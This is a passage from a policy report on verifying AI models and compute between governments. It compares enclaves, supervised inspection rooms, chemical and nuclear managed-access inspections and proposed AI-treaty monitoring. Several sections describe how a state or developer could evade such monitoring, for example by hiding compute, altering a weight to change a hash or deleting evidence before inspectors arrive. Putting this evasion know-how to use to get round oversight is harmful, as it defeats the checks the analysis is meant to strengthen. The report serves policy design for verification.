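Mistakes in the software could also undermine a proof. FlashProve's developers used a computer proof checker to verify the protocol, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) still lists verifying compliance with "AI pacing requirements" as a possible use. Proofs could suit rival states better than enclaves, because either side can write its own checking software and neither has to trust the other's chips. For now, FlashProve's 1,024-token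 limit rules out long tests such as AISI's simulated network attack, which allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

### What the results give away

Enclaves hide the weights and the questions, and zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights, but neither limits what people can learn from the model's answers. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's replies to prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, so any dangerous instructions in those replies would have left the enclave.

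An enclave can release a single score instead, as in *Attestable Audits*. This protects the developer better but makes the test less informative. For example, AISI could not have known from a score alone that Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower in the office network rather than at the industrial controls.

Full replies also bring back the danger of distillation, and the developer can't watch for it because the enclave hides the questions. The program that both sides approve would have to limit the number and length of replies.

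A score alone can reveal a sensitive capability. If the enclave's output shows that the US developer's model can break into a company network, the European regulator has a new secret to protect. A rival state's regulator would learn the same thing from that score, no matter how well the enclave protected the weights.

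## Supervised inspection rooms for source code and models

Software companies have an older method than enclaves and proofs for showing secrets to foreign governments. They let government experts read source code in a room or on a system that the company controls.

Microsoft started letting governments review Windows source code in January 2003. Microsoft (2003) announced that NATO had joined its Government Security Program, along with Atlas, an organisation acting for Russia's government communications agency. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003) reported that Microsoft considered more than 60 countries eligible and judged them by their intellectual property laws and their attitude to intellectual property. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reported that reviewers could read the code but could not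 alter it, disclose it or turn it into a working program.

The programme now covers more than 100 agencies from over 40 countries and international organisations, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. Agencies can read selected code on a secure website or visit one of four inspection centres for deeper analysis. Microsoft usually requires them to read the code online before they visit. It says agencies can use the website to look for vulnerabilities, although an agency that finds one might keep it secret and exploit it.

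### The Russian review of Pentagon software

In 2016 the US company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) let a Russian firm, Echelon, read the source code of ArcSight. The US military used this program to detect attacks on its networks, including a network that carried classified information. HPE needed a Russian certificate to sell ArcSight to public bodies in Russia. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that Echelon had done the review for a Russian defence agency and was also an official testing laboratory for the FSB, Russia's security service.

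HPE held the review at one of its research centres outside Russia, supervised it closely and let no code leave the building. The company said this left its code "in no way compromised". Former US intelligence officials and ArcSight employees disagreed, because a reviewer who spots a flaw can remember it. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the firm found vulnerabilities in half of the software it reviewed. Echelon's president told Reuters that he had to report vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but that he did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission.

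HPE's precautions could stop Echelon from copying the code, but not from learning from it. Nobody Reuters spoke to knew of any hack that resulted from the review, and an attacker who knew of a flaw in ArcSight would still have had to get past firewalls and other defences. So the case is evidence of a risk rather than of actual damage.

HPE did not tell the Pentagon agency that ran the networks about the inspection, and military contracts did not require it to. An AI developer that lets one government's inspectors in could expose customers in other countries in the same way. Those customers might reasonably want contracts that require the developer to tell them about inspections.

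### The Huawei centre

In Britain, the developer came from a rival state. Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied much of the equipment in British telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the government. Huawei paid the staff, but they needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. Visitors had to hand over their phones at the door and could not bring cameras (Garside, 2016).

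The board that oversaw the work was chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the eavesdropping agency GCHQ, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The centre moved to new premises in 2018. British officials checked that the building was secure, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

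That year the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

The centre had much more trouble showing that the code it inspected was the code in use. Its staff needed reproducible builds to compare with the versions Huawei supplied from China, but Huawei did not have them. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could turn the same source code into different programs. By early 2019 one broadband product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version.

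The centre had verified eight builds by the board's *Annual Report 2020*, about nine years after opening. Each was still a "bespoke project", and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain this approach. The centre also had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because Britain's four operators used different ones. Huawei promised matching builds for all the official network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

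The board advised the government in its *2016 Annual Report* that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, but by 2019 it could offer only "limited assurance". The inspections had made the board less confident in Huawei, which is a good sign that Huawei's money had not bought a favourable verdict.

Inspection also gave Britain knowledge that Huawei lacked. In 2019 the centre found a vulnerability of national significance and delayed giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first. Customers elsewhere may have had the same equipment, and for a time a body linked to GCHQ knew more about the flaw than the company that could fix it. An AI developer would want to agree in advance how soon inspectors must tell it what they find.

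Staff could do the centre's core work only inside the secure building. During the pandemic, product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*. US export controls also delayed some of the centre's testing tools. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to the organisations it names, and the listing soon covered the centre as part of Huawei's British business. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company that was not on the list.

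By July 2020 the NCSC feared that tighter US rules would stop it from properly assessing some Huawei products, and that month Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. The government has since closed the oversight board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### Kaspersky's openness and the American ban

In October 2017, after the United States had banned federal agencies from using its products, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky promised to open centres where governments could review its code, Fortune (2017) reported. It now has 13, according to Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative*. Visitors can build the software from the source code and compare the result with the version that customers receive, a check that Huawei struggled to provide.

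Kaspersky refuses to admit intelligence or law enforcement agencies that can carry out cyberattacks. AI developers may find this rule useful, though it is hard to apply to a body like the NCSC, which defends networks but belongs to an intelligence agency. The rule would probably have kept Echelon out of HPE's research centre because Echelon did work for the FSB.

By 2023 Kaspersky had spent more than $8.4 million on the initiative and hosted 60 reviews, according to its five-year figures. That is about $140,000 per review, but the spending also covered other parts of the initiative, so the reviews themselves cost less.

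In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from new business with Americans. It concluded that no possible safeguard would address the technical risks, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024). Antivirus software has deep access to a customer's computer, and the department feared that Kaspersky's staff could use this access on behalf of the Russian government. Inspecting the source code can't rule that out, because the company can change the code in a later update. An AI developer can likewise replace the model behind its API at any time after an inspection.

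### Trade agreements that restrict demands for source code

Russia made access to source code a condition of sale for ArcSight. Some trade agreements forbid governments from doing this, including the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement in Article 19.16. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) explains that the article makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation or proceeding, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, considers the exception too limited.

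A Canadian regulator investigating a particular American model could therefore ask for its source code, and a supervised room would be an obvious way to protect the code. Canada could not routinely demand the code of every American model before allowing its sale. This limit protects companies from governments that use market access to collect secrets, but regulators may need to read the code to find out whether there is anything to investigate.

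It is unclear whether such clauses cover weights, which come from training rather than from a programmer. The agreement also doesn't bind the EU, so the US developer in the earlier example could not use it against the Commission.

The United States used to promote these clauses widely. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for them in World Trade Organization talks on digital trade, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The Trump administration has started promoting them again, and its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from demanding American companies' source code as a condition of doing business there.

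### A room for a model

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer share some information about an AI model with only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Competitors planning a merger use similar "clean teams", small groups that read both companies' secrets and pass on only conclusions that the rest of the staff may see. A regulator's clean team could examine a model's internals and give its colleagues in Brussels a finding without the details behind it.

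An inspection by the European regulator in the earlier example might go like this:

1. The regulator tests the model over a network first and lists the questions it could not answer that way.
2. The two sides agree on a few named inspectors, who pass security checks and leave their phones and computers outside.
3. The developer puts the weights on servers with no internet connection. A large model needs dozens of chips, so the room itself might contain only screens and keyboards.
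4. The developer's engineers read the inspectors' test programs before running them, in case one would hide pieces of the weights in its results.
5. The inspectors run their tests and write their notes on paper or on a computer that stays in the room.
6. A reviewer checks the notes and results before they leave.

If the developer can delete anything it likes during the final check, it could remove unfavourable findings. OpenAI had a similar power over METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. A fairer rule would let the developer object only to agreed kinds of material, such as weights, training methods and attack instructions, and disputes would go to someone both sides accept.

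The room would protect the weights very well. Suppose that an inspector secretly copied ten of the model's numbers a minute for eight hours a day:

- Numbers copied in a day: 10 × 60 × 8 = 4,800
- Time needed for a trillion: 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 4,800 = about 208 million days, or 570,000 years

Training methods are much easier to steal from an inspection room than weights, because an inspector could remember the proportions of a data recipe and write them down after leaving. Capability findings are just as easy to remember. A developer should therefore worry more about which documents it shows inspectors than about letting them analyse the weights. It could show the training records only to the one or two inspectors who need them.

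A room could also help inspectors confirm that the product they are shown matches the one in use, a problem that troubled the Huawei centre. The regulator can buy answers from the public service beforehand and bring them to the room. There, inspectors can use the weights to calculate how likely the model was to have written those answers, which a regulator testing remotely can't do. They would need to know the public service's standing instructions and settings, and the check wouldn't cover any model the developer switched to later.

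The developer's staff would see which parts of the model the inspectors examined. The Huawei centre limited Huawei's influence by running its own affairs, and Ernst & Young audited its independence every year. Even so, in 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to test. The oversight board found that the late deliveries had not affected the centre's work, but a developer could deliberately obstruct an inspection by delaying its responses.

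An allied regulator's staff might accept these conditions, and the developer would have little reason to fear what they remembered. The developer should assume that a rival government will learn everything its inspectors see. A room might still suit a narrow question, such as whether two weight files are identical, but it would be reckless to let a rival's inspectors study how an American model breaks into networks.

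### A European inspector in California

Putting the room in California would not by itself get the US developer around export controls, because of the deemed-export rule. US export controls have long applied to supervised reading. In 2003, for example, they covered Microsoft's offer to let governments see its cryptographic code, according to Route Fifty.

Without an order like the one of June 2026 in force, the developer would mainly have to keep the European expert from seeing controlled technology and source code. It could do this by showing the expert only the test results, since a score may not reveal either.

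Under an order like the June one, the developer would still need a licence, but an inspection room might make it easier to get. The Commerce Department could approve named inspectors on condition that they copied nothing and that someone reviewed their notes. This would be a much smaller concession than allowing the weights to be sent to Brussels.

The Commission might prefer a centre like the one in Banbury. The developer would own it, but European officials would vet and oversee it. The inspectors could then keep their questions further from the developer's headquarters. But the weights would have to be in Europe, and the centre would be another target for thieves. Under such an order, the developer would also need a licence to send the weights there.

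## Arms-control inspections and managed access

A state that signs an arms-control treaty may have to admit inspectors it would rather keep out, whereas a company that opens an inspection room usually chooses its visitors and sets the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this through managed access, which lets the inspected state hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons but requires it to help inspectors resolve the concern that prompted the inspection.

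Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) mostly visit sites that states have declared. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a US research centre, explains.

### A challenge inspection step by step

The convention's Verification Annex sets out the procedure, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* page reproduces it. An inspection of an undeclared site goes like this:

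1. **Request.** The suspicious state names the site and the breach it suspects. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a frivolous or abusive request, which takes a three-quarters vote. The OPCW chooses inspectors who are not nationals of either state.
2. **Notice.** The OPCW tells the inspected state which site it will visit at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
3. **Perimeter.** The inspected state can reject the requested boundary and propose another, which must enclose the whole of the original area. It must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, the state's own boundary applies.
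4. **Exits.** The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. Once at the boundary, the inspectors watch the exits themselves. They can check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.
5. **Briefing.** The state points out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. The inspectors then write a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place.
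6. **Access.** The inspectors must get in within 108 hours of reaching the country. They start with the least intrusive methods and have up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more.
7. **Report.** The state reads a draft and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets from circulating. The OPCW decides whether to agree.

With the minimum notice, the state could have five days between learning which site the inspectors want and letting them in. It could move a good deal of equipment in that time. Removing every chemical trace would be harder, and the inspectors can sample air, soil and waste water at the site's boundary while they wait.

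Inside the site, the state can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether the samples contain chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products, so that the inspectors don't learn the recipe of a commercial product. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The state can also use random selective access, under which the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings and see only those. Suppose that a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five. If the state is making weapons in one of them, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If it is using two, the chance of finding at least one is:

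1 − (15/20 × 14/19) = about 45 per cent

The state doesn't know which buildings the inspectors will choose, so it can't prepare only those for the visit.

The state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it isn't using the items it covers or the rooms it closes for the suspected breach. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspection report also assesses how much access and cooperation the inspectors got, so a state that obstructs them can't expect the report to clear it.

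This duty would be useful in disputes between allies over AI. Under such a rule, if the European Commission demanded an American model's weights, the developer could refuse to send them but would have to propose another way of answering the Commission's question. A developer that offered no alternative would be in breach, whatever its reasons for secrecy.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers requesting one after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma that killed about 43 people, and calls this "uncharted territory". Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state. The procedure is carefully designed, but nobody knows how well it would work if the host state were hostile.

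### Managed access to nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) strengthened its inspections after discovering in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. The Additional Protocol, which the agency approved in 1997 and states adopt individually, lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. They normally give 24 hours' warning, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

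Article 7 of the model protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, and to stop the spread of information that could help someone build nuclear weapons. The arrangements must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can tell the agency in advance where it will want managed access, which avoids some disputes when inspectors arrive.

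The concern about spreading weapons knowledge also applies to AI, as the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 showed.

Nuclear safeguards mainly restrain states without nuclear weapons. Britain, which has them, accepts inspections of its civil nuclear sites by voluntary offer, and it agreed its current protocol with the IAEA on that basis (UK government, 2018). The United States and China both lead in AI, and neither would accept a treaty that exempted the other's data centres from inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it puts the same duties on all its members.

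### Measuring an object that inspectors may not see

A shroud doesn't help if the secret object is the thing the inspectors have come to check, but they can measure it without seeing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

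A detailed measurement can reveal a warhead's design, so engineers developed the information barrier. A detector measures the object, a simple computer inside a sealed box compares the result with an agreed standard, and the box shows only a green or a red light.

Britain and Norway began working on such devices together in 2007. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so the two countries practised on mock weapons. In an exercise in Norway in 2009, the Norwegians played a fictional nuclear-armed state called Torland and the British played inspectors from a state without such weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. In Britain in 2010, they swapped roles for a second exercise, which focused on managed access.

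The two countries designed their information barrier jointly because either side might distrust it. The host might fear that the box secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors might fear that it always shows green. The inspectors can't take the box home to check it after it has measured a real warhead, because the box could then contain secrets. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to dismantle.

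A secure enclave that releases only an AI model's test score does a similar job to the information barrier that British and Norwegian engineers built for nuclear warhead inspections. The engineers kept their device as simple as possible so that both sides could understand every part, but nobody can understand every part of a modern AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors.

A green light may also fail to show that the object is a warhead. If the box checks only for weapons-grade plutonium, a plain lump of it would pass, and a state could hand over lumps for destruction while keeping its warheads.

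### The zero-knowledge warhead test

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check whether an object matches a genuine warhead without revealing anything about the warhead's design. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a row of detectors. Dense or thick parts let fewer neutrons through, so ordinary detectors would produce a kind of X-ray picture of the warhead.

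To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with a count beforehand. It chooses the counts so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. With three detectors, a total of 100 and invented counts, the test would look like this:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 30 | 70 | 50 |
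| **Total the inspectors see** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| **Total the inspectors see** | **130** | **100** | **100** |

If the object is genuine, the inspectors see 100 everywhere, a number they already knew. Real counts vary a little by chance, so the starting counts have to vary in the same way.

A dishonest host could load the first detector with 40 instead of 70 so that the fake passes. To catch this, the inspectors require the host to prepare two sets of detectors, then decide at random which set to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead they know to be genuine. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspectors will use it on the genuine warhead, where the first detector would show 70, exposing the cheating. The chance of fooling them ten times in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in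 1,000.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations, and a team including Glaser and Goldston later tried it on steel and aluminium cubes. The inspectors still need one warhead they know is genuine. They might choose it at random from missiles in service, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on them.

Comparing two AI models is much easier than comparing two warheads, because hashes show whether two weight files are identical. But a state could give a banned model a completely different hash by changing a single weight. Unlike a fake warhead, which doesn't explode, the altered model would work as well as the original and be just as dangerous.

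### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Many of its experts were on loan from governments that kept paying them. Iraq hid documents and equipment, so in 1996 UNSCOM began listening to the radio messages of the security units it suspected of moving them.

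In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had taken over UNSCOM's eavesdropping and hidden its own listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. These devices reportedly picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's leaders knowing. US officials said the eavesdropping had served the UN's mission.

By then the inspections had stopped. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. The targets included security organisations that UNSCOM had been studying. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it refused to let them return until November 2002.

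The affair shows that a state may be right about espionage even when it is also hiding something. It doesn't show that inspections are useless, since UNSCOM had destroyed large quantities of weapons. The UN made the staff of UNSCOM's successor its own employees, and the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps nationals of the accusing state off the inspection team, but neither rule covers equipment. An AI treaty that left monitoring devices in a rival's data centre would create the same opportunity for spying as the cameras in Iraq did.

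### The failure of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspection system. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected breaches. The draft included confidentiality rules and would have required inspectors to be as unintrusive as possible.

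The United States rejected the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would endanger national security and confidential business information without doing much to catch cheats. That December the US also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

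Drug companies had worried that visitors could steal production methods or valuable strains of microbes. A factory can use the same fermentation tanks for vaccines and for anthrax, so inspectors would have had to look closely at legitimate businesses. They might also have come across secret American research on defences against germ weapons, which the New York Times revealed in September 2001.

The chemical industry had similar secrets, yet it largely supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies helped shape the rules on confidentiality and took part in trial inspections before the treaty was complete. Chemical inspectors also have an easier job, because they can test for a list of specific substances. A biological sample is harder to judge, since researchers may keep a dangerous microbe for good reasons.

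Frontier AI resembles the biological case more closely, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and its developers have valuable secrets in the places inspectors would want to see. Governments that want an AI treaty would benefit from running trial inspections with developers before they settle its text.

### Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan so far. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a frontier model. Inspectors would have to check that a state's declared projects follow the rules, for example that a developer tested whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. They would also have to check that the state has no undeclared projects in known or hidden data centres.

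The plan has six "layers", each meant to provide evidence on its own. The table combines whistleblowers and interviews in one row. The table's last column gives the worst case if the protections fail.

| Method | What it would measure | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of the programs each chip ran | Potentially the weights, code and data |
| Taps on the cables between chips | The data that the chips exchange | Parts of the model and its training data |
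| Power meters and other sensors | Whether a site's activity matches its declared work | How busy the site is and roughly what it does |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Breaches that staff know about | Training methods and anything else staff know |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can collect | No agreed limit |

Baker and colleagues want devices to analyse most of this data confidentially, so that inspectors see conclusions instead of raw recordings. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet. Until researchers make substantial progress, a state could probably get around all methods that rely on chips, taps or sensors. Whistleblowers and interviews are available now, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

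The sensors would support a kind of bookkeeping. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

- Operations in 30 days: 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 seconds = about 10²⁵
- Operations in the declared projects: 8 × 10²⁴
- Unexplained operations: 2 × 10²⁴

The declaration omits a fifth of the computing work, which over five months would be enough to train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The method depends on accurate sensors. If inspectors could estimate the total only to within 10 per cent, the state could hide 10²⁴ operations a month and reach the same threshold in ten months.

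The inspectors also need to know that the declared projects are real. Under this plan, physically guarded chips would repeat selected parts of the declared work and compare the results. Those chips would have to receive the developer's code and data, so the two states would need a small computing centre that both could guard.

Researchers have started to test parts of such an inspection. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip to check the owner's description of its work. The recordings include cases in which the chip was training a model while its owner claimed that it was only serving customers. An inspector would have to catch this kind of lie in a frontier data centre, where thousands of chips work at once.

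*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a computing cluster where it connects to the outside world. A device there would record fingerprints of the traffic, and neither side would have to trust the other's processors. An inspector could not read a message from its fingerprint, but could later use the fingerprint to check whether the operator had handed over the right message. The method can help establish what a data centre did, but inspectors would need other methods to determine whether the treaty allowed it.

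Ordinary inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres, chip factories and storage sites as "currently deployable", but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites the IAEA, which combines inspections with remote surveillance, environmental sampling, satellite imagery and nuclear material accounting.

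A determined state would look for gaps between these methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models underwater, and whether others could find the machines by their heat, noise or appearance.

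### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

An AI treaty could not reliably limit the number of copies of a model, because a state that deletes a file of weights in front of inspectors may have kept a perfect copy elsewhere. Destroying a missile, by contrast, leaves the state with one fewer. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and the chemical inspectors can't search people who leave a site.

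Models also change faster than inspectors work. The OPCW has 20 days to draft a report on a challenge inspection, and Mythos Preview became much better at simulated attacks within about a month under the same name. A developer can also make an existing model more capable by giving it better scaffolding, without further training.

Chips are easier to count than models because they are physical objects and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, 10,000 of them need 10 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. Most plans for AI treaties therefore start with hardware. But a chip count measures a state's capacity and doesn't show how the state is using it. A few dozen chips may also be enough to run a finished model, so rules that cover only projects with thousands of chips would miss a small team using such a model for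 cyberattacks.

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training models above a certain size, and China suspects a data centre in Texas of breaking the agreement. Under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors would arrive after at least 12 hours' notice and might wait another 108 hours to get in. The operator could delete the evidence in minutes. The inspectors would need records that the operator could not alter after the request, such as digital fingerprints already stored by a device both countries had checked.

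With such records, managed access could work fairly well. The operator could switch off its screens and keep the weights encrypted. Inspectors from a third country could choose servers at random and ask what each had been doing on certain dates. If 50 of the site's 1,000 servers had taken part in forbidden training, checking 60 would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Large training runs need many machines, so random checks suit a data centre better than the chemical site, where only one building was in violation.

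If the United States refused to show what a server had been doing, it would have to offer another explanation. It could repeat part of the work on the jointly guarded machines and let the inspectors see only whether the result matched the stored fingerprint. Few countries have enough experts to supply neutral inspectors, and those that do might want American secrets too.

An allied regulator usually wants to know what a particular model can do, not whether a hidden one exists, so it doesn't need most of these measures. It could use the shrouds and the duty to offer alternatives without installing sensors in every data centre.

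### Safety research that rivals could share

In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered which areas of AI safety research geopolitical rivals could work on together. For each area, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas.

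Verification is a sensible place to start. Chinese and American engineers could design a power sensor together and test it on a small open-weight model without either side having to bring any secrets. Each would also have a reason to look for the other's tricks, as Britain and Norway did with their box. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also guide evaders.

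Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because the questions and transcripts can contain hazardous knowledge. The two sides could more safely agree on what a test report should include and how to raise the alarm when a model does something dangerous.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

The United States and China took a small step of that sort in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held talks on AI on the eve of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

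The United States and China described their agreement slightly differently. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list of results in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to AI throughout. More importantly, neither side defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two governments would tell each other. A government could therefore keep quiet about a serious accident without clearly breaking the agreement.

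Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, also said US-China talks must not "drift toward global governance". An inspection body with powers over American developers would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails".

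US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one example the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). But neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

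Such a promise would be very hard to verify. Inspectors could examine a model's weights for months without learning whether an officer had approved a strike. They would have to see how each country's armed forces give orders, and both governments guard that at least as closely as their AI models.

By early December, neither the United States nor China had let the other inspect a model or a data centre, or announced plans to do so. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

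## Pharmaceutical dossiers and reliance on another country's inspectors

Governments already examine medicines made by companies in rival countries. An American company that wants to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and China gives each regulator its manufacturing method and the results of its animal and human tests, because none will allow the sale otherwise. Companies limit what they expose by dividing some files between readers. Regulators also save work by accepting another regulator's inspection or findings instead of repeating them, a practice called reliance.

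### The five modules of a drug application

Drug companies used to write a different application for each region. In November 2000, regulators and companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a single format, the Common Technical Document. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) sets out the format's five modules.

| Module | Contents |
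|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, the proposed label and other papers for one region |
| 2 | Summaries of the modules that follow |
| 3 | Quality, including how the company makes the drug and checks each batch |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies |
| 5 | Studies in people |

Only Module 1 is specific to a region. Module 3 holds the process knowledge that a competitor would most like to have.

The format determines where a study goes in the file, not which studies a company must do, so the regulators could share it while still disagreeing about evidence. By early 2025, at least 11 jurisdictions, including China, accepted the electronic version, according to *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from the professional society RAPS.

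### A part that the applicant can't read

The company that sells a medicine often buys the active ingredient from another manufacturer, which doesn't want its customer to learn the recipe. But the seller is responsible for the medicine's quality and has to know what it is buying. The EU deals with this through a split dossier called the active substance master file. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* (2018), the ingredient maker writes it in two physically separate parts. The Applicant's Part goes to the seller and the regulator, and the Restricted Part goes only to the regulator.

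The seller learns the ingredient's structure, impurities and shelf life, and gets a short outline of the manufacturing process. The Restricted Part contains the reaction conditions, the temperatures and the evidence that the critical steps work.

Several rules stop the ingredient maker from hiding too much or letting the file go out of date:

- The Applicant's Part must tell the seller enough to take full responsibility for the ingredient's quality. If it doesn't, the regulator can ask the ingredient maker to add to it.
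- A letter of access gives the regulator permission to use the file for a particular medicine.
- Every regulator gets identical documents, with a version number on each part.
- The ingredient maker may not change its process without telling the sellers and the regulators.

European authorities can also share their assessments of a master file, so one regulator can rely on another's reading of the secret part.

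Biological ingredients, such as proteins grown in living cells, don't qualify for a master file. Their quality depends so much on the production process that a seller who didn't know the process couldn't take responsibility for the product.

### What the law promises in return

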